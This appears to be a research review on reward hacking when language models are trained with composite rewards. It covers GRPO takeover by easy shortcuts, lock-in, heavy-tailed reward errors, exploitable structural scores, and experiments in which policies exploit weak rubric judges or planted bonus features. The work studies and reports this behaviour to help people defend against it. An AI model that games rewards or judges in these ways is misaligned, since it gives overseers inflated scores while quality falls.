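With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the easy action earns 1.10 on average and the main action earns 1.01. If true quality is 0.9 × main + 0.1 × secondary, the main action's true quality is 0.83, because it earns the main signal 91% of the time and the secondary one 10% of the time. The easy action's true quality is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. A policy that moves entirely from the main action to the easy one raises its composite score by 9% and loses more than three quarters of its true quality.

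True quality first rises because training initially favours the main action, then falls as the easy action takes over. Li and colleagues start the policy at 50% null, 5% easy and 45% main. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push on an action is its probability times the difference between its expected reward and the policy's average. The average starts at about 0.51, so the main action gets a push of 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.23 and the easy action only 0.05 × 0.59 = 0.03. The main action replaces the null action, and true quality rises. Once the null action has almost disappeared, the average is close to 1.01. This is about the same as the main action's expected reward, so the main action stops growing. The easy action's expected reward is still 0.09 above the average, so it grows, slowly at first and then faster. True quality falls towards 0.19, while the composite rises throughout.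 With GRPO and groups of eight, the easy action reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates in their calculation.

The support desk's policy would go through the same two phases if it started from the reference policy and trained without a KL penalty. At first, the correct grouping gets a push of about 0.016 and shared wording about 0.002, so training mostly replaces single tickets with correct groupings. True quality rises, and anyone who checked only during this phase would conclude that the reward worked. Once single tickets are rare, shared wording gets the larger push because its composite score is higher, and true quality eventually falls well below where it started.

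### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that the easy action's probability tends to 1 whatever mixture of the three actions the policy starts with, provided η and ρ are both below 1. The theorem applies to GRPO with any combining rule that treats the signals alike, never lowers the total when a signal rises, and gives a higher total for one satisfied signal than for none. A sum meets these conditions, as does a rule that gives the same total for one satisfied signal as for two. Taking the lower of the two scores does not, because the total is zero when only one signal is satisfied.

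The theorem applies to a fairly restricted setting, with binary signals, one prompt with three actions, and no KL penalty in the loss. It also follows the average update, without the noise of sampled groups. It describes where training ends, which may be far beyond any realistic run. For example, with ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and an easy action that starts at 1%, the takeover needs about a million updates. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that standardise each signal separately before adding them. One such method, started from the same policy as above, stayed with the main action when η was 0.2.

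The takeover is not always hacking. Li and colleagues' definition requires that, for every policy that maximises the composite, some other policy has a strictly lower composite and a strictly higher true quality. If true quality is the main signal alone, this holds whenever ρ is above 0. If true quality is a weighted sum, the condition is still ρ·wP > wA, whatever the compatibility, and the loss is

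(1 − η)(ρ·wP − wA),

which is 0.64 in the example. The loss grows with ρ, although the easy action's lead in composite shrinks. A main goal that the policy nearly always achieves can thus still lose to a slightly more reliable shortcut, and a lot of quality goes with it.

### Why a small weight may not protect

One remedy is to give the secondary signal less weight. If the main signal has weight 1 and the secondary signal has weight w, the main action has the higher expected reward whenever w is below ρ. A weight of 0.1 would meet this condition on all but the hardest prompts.

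GRPO weakens this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and four of them are short. With w = 0.1, the short answers earn 0.1 and the long ones 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. With w = 0.001, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.0005, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. If only one of the eight were short, its advantage would be +2.65 at either weight.

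The weight matters again if even one answer in the group is correct. If one of the four long answers is correct and w = 0.1, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, the short wrong answers −0.2 and the long wrong ones −0.6. Training then discourages short wrong answers, though less than long wrong ones. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many groups contain no correct answer. About 6% of groups of eight contain none when each answer has a 30% chance of being correct, but 66% contain none when the chance is 5%.

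Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for two starting policies when no answer can earn both signals (η = 0). One policy chooses the main action 85% of the time and the easy one 5%, and the other chooses the main action 10% of the time and the easy one 60%.

| Main success rate ρ | Limit from expected reward | GRPO, mostly main at the start | GRPO, mostly easy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
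| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none down to 0.001 |

On easy prompts, GRPO tolerates larger weights than the expected rewards imply, and any weight below the main signal's is safe. On hard prompts, the safe range is smaller and depends on the starting policy. When ρ was 0.2 or less, even the policy that started out mostly choosing the main action ended up choosing the easy action at every weight tested. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so one fixed weight may be safe for only some of them. In Li and colleagues' experiments with language models, smaller weights did not reliably prevent the takeover.

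Leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes the weight matter again. In the group with no correct answers, the advantages would be ±0.05 at w = 0.1 and ±0.0005 at w = 0.001, and the limit would again be ρ. This helps only if the weight is low enough, since otherwise the plain sum still leads to the easy action.

### Lock-in

Once easy outputs dominate the samples, the policy has few examples from which to learn the hard signal. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* calls this "shortcut lock-in" and reports that it can happen quickly. In training on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the composite score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

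The training there used groups of eight answers per prompt. If all prompts were equally hard, 91% of groups would contain at least one correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, 53% at 0.090, and 8% at 0.01. In groups with no correct answer, the accuracy signal is 0 for every answer and cannot affect the ranking, so format and length determine the whole update. As the policy shifts towards short, well-formatted wrong answers, fewer groups contain a correct answer that could reverse the shift.

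The mathematics example differs from the takeover in the two-signal model because the reward still ranks the best output first. A correct answer with good format and length would earn 3 points, and a wrong one at most 2. But the policy has almost stopped producing such correct answers, so more varied sampling or easier problems might help. In the two-signal model, the easy action has the highest expected composite, so sampling the main action more often would only delay the takeover.

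When two outputs earn equal rewards, the one that is more probable early in training tends to extend its lead. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) contrast ordinary gradient training, which often uses little or no KL penalty, with the policy that exactly maximises reward minus a KL penalty. That policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), so two outputs with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference policy. In gradient training with rewards of 0 or 1, the log-odds between two rewarded outputs change in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, so the more common output pulls further ahead. This drift stops only when every sampled output earns the reward.

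The same paper shows that training on one prompt can affect the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before this training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, because updates from the other 63 problems made that answer less likely. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. Larger learning rates could make hacking grow in both conditions, but it remained higher when the problems shared a wrong answer.

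With a brevity reward, a short template probably plays the same role as the shared wrong answer. The template can earn the reward on every prompt, whereas most correct answers are right for only one. Rewarding the template on one prompt would then make it more likely on all the others.

### Rare, extreme errors

Everything described so far can happen with signals between 0 and 1, but signals without an upper limit can also have rare, enormous errors. These errors can be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. When a sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one extreme term usually accounts for most of it. One signal's error can therefore determine which outputs get the highest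 composite scores. Lowering that signal's weight makes its errors smaller, but they remain heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty may not help when rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed. For any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit by making rare, extreme outputs slightly more likely.

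Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new policy could raise the share of outputs with rewards above 10,000 to 0.05% and otherwise match the reference policy. This would increase the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.005. If the threshold were one million, a share of 0.0005% would give the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00007. If the reward instead had a light-tailed distribution, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), a gain of 10 by this method would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

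In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all outputs stay the same, so true quality barely changes if it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where the reward can be arbitrarily high while the policy is no more useful than before training. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They consider the outcome likely when designers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target.

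A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this particular failure. But clipping scores discards useful information when the extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward didn't reflect them.

True quality need not fall if errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which further optimisation is harmful.

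Independence between quality and error is a strong assumption. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined what happens without it. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising even when the two are correlated. In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest, so pushing the score up drives quality to its minimum.

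Scores from real reward models may not be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search could not cover every sequence, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

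If the tails are light, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think that error and quality depend on each other, and a variation on one of their examples shows that a little dependence is enough. Let true quality be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For outputs with quality between −1 and 1, the score adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2; for all others the score is exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. Outputs with scores above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those with scores above 3 average only 0.34, because nearly all of them have quality between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Capping the signals would not remove this kind of dependence. The support desk's signals cannot exceed 1, and its policy still ends up with groups based on shared wording.

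## What happens when cohesion, size and similar structural scores are optimised?

The support desk's cohesion and size are structural scores, which depend only on the arrangement. Software engineers have long used such scores to decide which pieces of code belong together, and similar scores exist for data clusters and passages of text.

None of the studies below trained a policy on its structural scores. They either used a search algorithm to optimise the scores or compared ready-made arrangements. A search algorithm works on one input at a time. It changes an arrangement, rescores it and keeps the changes that help, but it learns nothing that it could apply to the next input. Search is a good test of a score because it seeks out the arrangements that score highest. It is weaker evidence about training, because a policy learns only from outputs that it sometimes produces, and a KL penalty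 may keep it from producing rare ones. But a trick that works on every input, such as giving each item its own group, is easy for a policy to learn and repeat.

### Single classes in new modules

Software restructuring is the best-documented case. Schröder, van der Feltz and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Software Re-Modularization*, tried to reorganise the code of the payment company Adyen, which had more than 5.5 million lines in hundreds of modules. A module there is a package of one or more classes, the basic units of a Java program. The search algorithm proposed sets of moves, each taking one class to a different module, and graded every proposal on four objectives:

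- Cohesion is the number of dependencies between classes in the same module, divided by the largest number possible.
- Coupling is the number of dependencies between modules, which should be low.
- Rebuild cost is an estimate of how much code Adyen has to recompile after typical changes.
- The number of moves should also be low, because large reorganisations are risky.

The algorithm did not add these up. It used a Pareto search, which looks for proposals that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. The best proposals for three of the objectives brought these improvements:

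| Proposal with the best | Cohesion | Coupling | Rebuild cost | Classes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 205.1% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 170 |
| Coupling | 151.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 138 |
| Rebuild cost | 55.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 67 |

If Adyen had added the three percentages with equal weights, the first proposal would have won easily, because cohesion was much easier to raise than anything else.

Proposals with high cohesion tended to create many new modules with only a few classes each. Schröder and colleagues saw the search repeatedly move single classes into new modules, which raised the score without improving the code. Cohesion was still rising after 72 hours. They suspect that it would have stopped rising only when every module held one class, a structure that no developer would accept. The proposal with the best cohesion also improved coupling, even though coupling should discourage new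 modules.

The formula for cohesion explains the pattern. A module with ten classes and 18 of the 90 possible dependencies between them has a cohesion of 0.20. If the search removes a class with two of those dependencies, 16 out of 72 remain and cohesion rises to 0.22. The score rises whenever the removed class has fewer dependencies than the average class in the module, which has 3.6 here. Unless all the classes have the same number of dependencies, at least one is below average, so the search can nearly always raise the module's score by removing a class.

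How the researchers chose this measure may have contributed. They also tried two other cohesion measures, based on which classes change together and which are used together, but dropped both because the search improved them less. They later recommended that others revisit these two measures. A large improvement during tuning is a poor reason to choose a measure, since a measure that is easy to exploit will also improve a lot.

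The developers' verdicts were more favourable than this might suggest. Eleven developers reviewed 13 suggestions of one to ten moves each, nearly all of which improved at least two of cohesion, coupling and rebuild cost without worsening the third. They agreed in every case that the classes were in the wrong place, although two developers disagreed about one suggestion. They considered the proposed destination accurate or partly accurate in seven cases, and they approved none of the new modules. The scores were thus more useful for identifying misplaced classes than for deciding where to move them. Developers also endorsed changes that mainly reduced rebuild cost, which the team had designed to measure a real burden on the company. Because the suggestions were small and filtered, the verdicts are weak evidence about the proposals with the highest scores.

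### Do the measures match developers' choices?

Existing software shows what developers build when nobody is optimising a score. *An Empirical Study of Cohesion and Coupling* (Paixao, Harman and colleagues, 2018) examined 233 successive releases of ten systems. The developers' structures scored significantly better on cohesion and coupling than arbitrary ones, so the measures track something developers care about. An evolutionary search could still improve the scores by 25% on average, but only by changing more than 57% of the structure.

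When the search also had to limit disruption, it improved cohesion by 22.5% while changing no more than developers already tolerated. Most of the measured gain was therefore achievable fairly close to the existing design. Limiting disruption serves much the same purpose as a KL penalty, with the current design in place of the reference policy. It keeps the search near the kinds of structures for which there is some evidence that the measure works. The measure scores real designs above random ones, but this is weaker evidence that it works for a design optimised to score well above both.

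Professionals' opinions gave the measures less support. Simons, Singer and White (2015), in *Search-based Refactoring*, asked software engineers to rate how understandable, reusable and flexible a design was on a seven-point scale. Each respondent rated one of ten designs for a cash machine or a cruise-booking system. Five experienced engineers had drawn up the designs without an optimiser. The researchers compared 49 usable responses with five measures, mostly counts of features such as classes, methods and couplings. The 15 correlations between ratings and measures ranged from −0.27 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant.

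With 49 responses, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.28 to reach significance, so the survey could easily have missed a modest relationship. The strongest correlation had the expected sign, as designs with more coupling seemed less understandable. The survey did not test cohesion, because the usual cohesion measures require source code and the respondents saw only diagrams. Their comments are perhaps more informative than the correlations, because they raised factors that measures computed from structure alone leave out. In 22 responses on understandability, they asked for information that the diagram lacked, such as the program's behaviour or requirements. In 24 responses on reusability, they said that the answer depended on the problem.

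Cohesion measures often conflict. Simons and colleagues cite an experiment by Ó Cinnéide and colleagues, who applied more than 3,000 automated refactorings to eight Java systems. A refactoring reorganises code without changing what the program does. They accepted any refactoring that improved at least one of five cohesion measures, then recorded how the others changed. Pairs of measures disagreed in 55% of cases. In 38% of all cases one measure improved while the other got worse, and in 17% only one changed. They later extended the work to ten systems and over 78,000 refactorings, and again found many conflicts.

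When two measures move in opposite directions, at most one of them can correctly indicate whether cohesion improved. In a composite reward, though, such conflicts offer some protection, because a change that exploits one measure may lower another. Changes that raise several measures for the same bad reason are more dangerous. One refactoring in the experiment moved a method (a piece of a class's behaviour) up to a more general parent class, which often improved two of the measures at once. If the parent had other subclasses, they inherited a method that might have nothing to do with them. This is a common error in working software, and neither measure detected it.

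### What cluster scores reward

Clustering algorithms divide data points into groups, and analysts often judge the result with structural scores. Four common ones work as follows:

| Score | How to compute it | What it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | For each point, let a be the average distance to the rest of its group and b the average distance to the nearest other group. Average (b − a) / max(a, b). | Tiny, remote groups, if the average is over groups |
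| Davies–Bouldin | For each group, find the other group with the highest ratio of combined spread to distance between centres. Average these ratios; lower is better. | One huge group and several tiny ones |
| Caliński–Harabasz | Divide the spread between groups by the spread within them, and multiply by (n − k) / (k − 1) for n points in k groups. | Compact groups of similar size |
| Dunn | Divide the smallest distance between points in different groups by the largest distance within any group. | Splitting off outliers |

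In *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022) tested 52 such scores as optimisation targets. For each of 62 datasets with expert groupings, they fixed the number of groups and searched for the grouping that maximised each score. The search moved one point at a time and started from many groupings, including the experts' own, so it would have kept the expert grouping if a score had ranked it highest. Most scores led to groupings that matched the experts' poorly.

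Some of the failures closely resemble the desk's group of ten. The researchers measured how unequal the group sizes were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups are the same size and approaches 1 when one group holds almost everything. The median was 0.98 for the silhouette averaged over groups and 0.95 for Davies–Bouldin, but only 0.13 for Caliński–Harabasz. The way the silhouette is averaged matters. Suppose 996 points form one loose group with an average silhouette of 0.30, and two remote pairs score 0.99 each. The average over all 1,000 points is 0.30, but the four points in the pairs raise the average over the three groups to 0.76.

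The Davies–Bouldin result also shows that closing one loophole may help little. This version of the score treated a group with a single point as infinitely spread out, so the search could not gain from such groups. Group sizes were still extremely unequal, presumably because a group of two or three very close points works almost as well.

Equal group sizes did not guarantee a good grouping either. A few scores did much better than the rest, including the share of each point's nearest neighbours that belong to its own group. Gagolewski and colleagues effectively constrained group size for this score by ruling out very small groups. They also introduced a variant of the Dunn index that compares only near neighbours, which matched the experts far better than the older versions did. Structural scores can therefore remain useful under strong optimisation in some settings, at least when the number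 of groups is already fixed.

Structural scores can favour too few groups. In *ARIA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents to play games such as bargaining and twenty questions. Their method groups messages with similar intentions and gives each message its group's average reward. To choose the number of groups for negotiation, they put the silhouette, Caliński–Harabasz and inverted Davies–Bouldin scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average was highest at two groups, which was too coarse to distinguish the moves that matter in a negotiation.

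Yang and colleagues attribute this to the high similarity between messages. The Caliński–Harabasz formula also favours fewer groups. With 1,000 messages, its factor (n − k) / (k − 1) is 998 for two groups and 498.5 for three, so adding a third group has to double the ratio of between-group to within-group spread to match the two-group score. Averaging several scores does not help if they all favour coarse groupings.

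Yang and colleagues replaced the average with a measure of how much the messages' rewards change when the algorithm splits off one more group. They stopped splitting once this change had stayed below 0.01 for several splits in a row. Agents trained with the complete method outperformed those trained with other methods, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new measure. The measure's advantage is that it depends on what the groups are for. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (2020) points out that different groupings of the same data can be best for different purposes, and a score computed from distances alone can't take that purpose into account.

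### Splitting documents

Programs that answer questions from documents usually cut each document into chunks, retrieve the chunks that seem relevant and pass them to a language model. The scores for such chunks come close to those of the support desk. de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026), in *Adaptive Chunking*, average five scores with equal weights:

- Cohesion is the average similarity between the parts of a chunk and the chunk as a whole.
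- Contextual fit is the similarity between a chunk and the text around it.
- Size is the share of chunks that have between 100 and 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words).
- Block integrity is the share of paragraphs, tables and similar units that no cut divides.
- Reference completeness is the share of pronouns that stay in the same chunk as the thing they refer to.

A composite of this kind can block the easiest way to raise cohesion. Chunks of five sentences each had the highest cohesion of any method, 78.4%, but many were too small or cut through a paragraph. Their average over the five scores was 73.3%, the lowest of all, compared with 90.7% for the best single method.

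The composite, however, is also biased towards larger chunks. Removing a cut can never lower block integrity or reference completeness, and an undivided document gets full marks on both. Contextual fit also tends to rise as chunks grow. Cohesion favours smaller chunks, but probably only the size score would stop an optimiser from leaving documents whole. Within the size limits, larger chunks scored higher. One splitter averaged 90.7% with a target of 1,100 tokens and 89.2% with a target of 600.

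The researchers used the composite only to choose among four splitting methods for each document, which is very weak optimisation. With the chosen chunks, a language model answered 65 of 99 questions, compared with 49 for each of two standard methods, and its answers were also more accurate. Better splitters may account for part of this gain, because all four candidates included a clean-up step that removed very small and very large chunks, and the two standard methods did not. The comparison also left out the best single splitter, so it is unclear how much choosing by composite score added.

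Semantic chunking is built around one structural score, cutting text where the similarity between neighbouring sentences drops. *MoC* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three other methods at the same average chunk length. Its neighbouring chunks were by far the most dissimilar, at 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.27 to 0.30 for the others, but it led to the worst answers of the four on the same set of questions. Cutting text into equal lengths gave better answers there, while semantic chunking did better on a different dataset, so the score is unreliable but not always misleading.

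Zhao and colleagues propose two replacements based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Boundary clarity is the perplexity of a chunk when the model has seen another chunk, divided by its perplexity alone. The ratio is close to 1 when the two chunks are independent. Chunk stickiness measures how densely the chunks of a document depend on each other. Of the four splitters, one based on a large language model had the best boundary clarity and also gave the best answers. *QChunker* (2026) also scores the independence of chunks, and combines this in a weighted sum with a measure of how well they cover the document without repetition. Neither result shows how these measures would behave as training rewards. For instance, a policy could avoid unclear boundaries by leaving the document in one piece.

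### Repairing a single measure

The group of ten goes unpenalised because the desk's size score depends only on the mean group size. The desk can fix this by scoring each group separately as 1 − |group size − 4| / 4, with a minimum of 0, and averaging the results. The group of ten then gets 0 and each single ticket 0.25, so the size score falls from 1.00 to 0.17 and the composite from 0.87 to 0.59.

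A second repair concerns cohesion, where a single ticket counts as 1 although there is nothing for it to be similar to. Adaptive Chunking leaves chunks with only one part out of its cohesion average. The desk could go further and count single tickets as 0. With equal weights, the composites change as follows:

| Grouping | Original | Size by group | Both repairs | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
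| Correct grouping | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Twelve single tickets | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0 |
| One group of ten and two single tickets | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Groups by shared wording | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

Both repairs work without changing the weights or lowering the correct grouping's score. They also fix the single-ticket problem at the earlier weights of 0.45 for cohesion, 0.45 for alignment and 0.10 for size, where single tickets now score 0.43 and the correct grouping scores 0.73.

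As with Davies–Bouldin, however, the next smallest groups may take their place. Splitting each correct group into two pairs, which halves both the size score and true quality, might raise cohesion to 0.90 and alignment to 0.85. At the same weights, the pairs would beat the correct grouping with a score of 0.84. The desk would have to look for such substitutes after every repair, and could do so with little compute by running a search against the new score before training.

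Neither repair affects the groups by shared wording, because each contains four tickets and there are no single-ticket groups to distort the average. The desk would have to change what cohesion measures, for example from similarity of wording to the share of ticket pairs in a group that the same fix resolved. If each problem has its own fix, the correct grouping gets a cohesion of 1.00 and the groups by shared wording get 0.17, since only one of the six pairs in each group shares a fix. Their composites become 0.90 and 0.66. But the desk knows the fix only after closing a ticket, so it could use this measure to train on old tickets but not to score new ones.

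## What happens when language models are trained on several quality scores at once?

Several research groups have published results from training language models on a composite reward. Quality often fell as the reward rose, which is a sign of reward hacking, though this did not happen in every run.

### Short wrong answers in mathematics

The lock-in described earlier comes from the mathematics experiments in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. In those experiments, accuracy collapsed but the equal-weight sum of accuracy, format and length still rose, because format and length together gained about 0.70 in five steps.

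The researchers trained two models this way and tested them on three other sets of competition problems. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, before | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 32.3 |
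| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, after | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 70.5 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost a third of its accuracy. The relative loss was greatest on the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, where accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%.

Format and length were hardly separate signals here. Training cut answers off at 3,000 tokens, and answers that reached the limit tended to lose reward on both, because they ended before the closing tags that the format required. Stopping early probably earned both rewards, which together made up two thirds of the total weight.

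The same reward nearly doubled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started with low accuracy. The training method also mattered. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second network to estimate expected reward instead of comparing answers within a group, Qwen3-4B-Instruct finished at 54.3% accuracy, close to where it began. Its format score reached only 53.5, so it had not fully learned the shortcut. Equal weights rewarded the shortcut in all these runs, but only some policies learned it well enough to lose accuracy.

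### A search agent with five signals

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model, and Verma trained only a small set of added weights. Its reward was a weighted sum of five signals:

- Correctness is the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer.
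- Grounding is the overlap between the answer and the passages that the agent retrieved.
- Three penalties discourage frequent searches, repeated queries and malformed search commands.

On held-out questions, exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, fell from an average of about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the training score rose to about 0.50. By then the grounding score was about 88%, and the agent made roughly one search per question. An agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the results can collect most of the secondary reward whether or not the phrase answers the question.

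At step 1,302 the run broke down completely, with answers growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the cause.

This is one practitioner's small-scale record, and its numbers are unreliable. Two later evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not established why they differ, and the gap is larger than the reported fall in exact match. A run that rewarded correctness alone also collapsed, so the secondary signals cannot be the only source of instability. The record is useful mainly because it shows the same pattern as better-controlled experiments.

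### Longer and worse medical answers

The best-controlled of these is the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with its own rubric of about 30 criteria. They then tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, using two scores. Coverage scores answers on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness scores them on the physician-written criteria mentioned earlier, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

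Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness more than halved. For a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

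The researchers tested several explanations other than the way the reward combines its criteria:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, KL penalty with β = 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| Sum, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

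Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped. This does not rule out length as a cause, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. When the KL penalty was strong enough to preserve appropriateness, it also removed two thirds of the gain in coverage.

The choice of judge affected the size of the fall but not its direction. The first judge, a language model, scored both measures and agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other. A second judge, from another company, gave lower scores throughout but ranked the models in nearly the same order. With a third, from the same family as the judge used in training, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. A team that checks its policy with a judge from the same family as the training judge may therefore underestimate the fall.

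The data were not the cause either, because appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers from the same collection. Each example had been chosen as the best of six candidates by rubric score, so mild selection on a rubric seems compatible with good answers, though the quality of the candidates may explain part of the improvement.

### Mistakes by the judge

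A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even when the judge is right. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies, which was not used in training, graded the results.

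To isolate the judge's mistakes, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also exploited the weak judge at a similarly increasing rate, so the problem was not limited to small models.

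The judges' most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. They also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

In real runs such mistakes come mixed together, and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants a known mistake. The reward is

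clean judge's score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for health questions (HealthBench).

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there. For the other six, the onset is the step at which the planted bonus had clearly pulled the reward away from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers:

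| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, compares a feature's odds of appearing in good answers with its odds of appearing in other answers. Within each dataset, the policy exploited a feature sooner when it was more strongly associated with good answers. Training on quality would make such a feature more common even without the bonus. The association also makes the exploitation harder to detect early, because the clean score and the bonus rise together at first.

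On a test of health answers, the original model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted feature scored 47.4. When the planted feature was self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, but the models trained with particular words and with blessings as the feature scored 44.4 and 43.2. Those two models exploited the flaw and still beat the original model, so they would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

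### Is the sum or the rubric to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues still found a reversal with the strong judge. Judges using the medical rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when asked for an overall opinion without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

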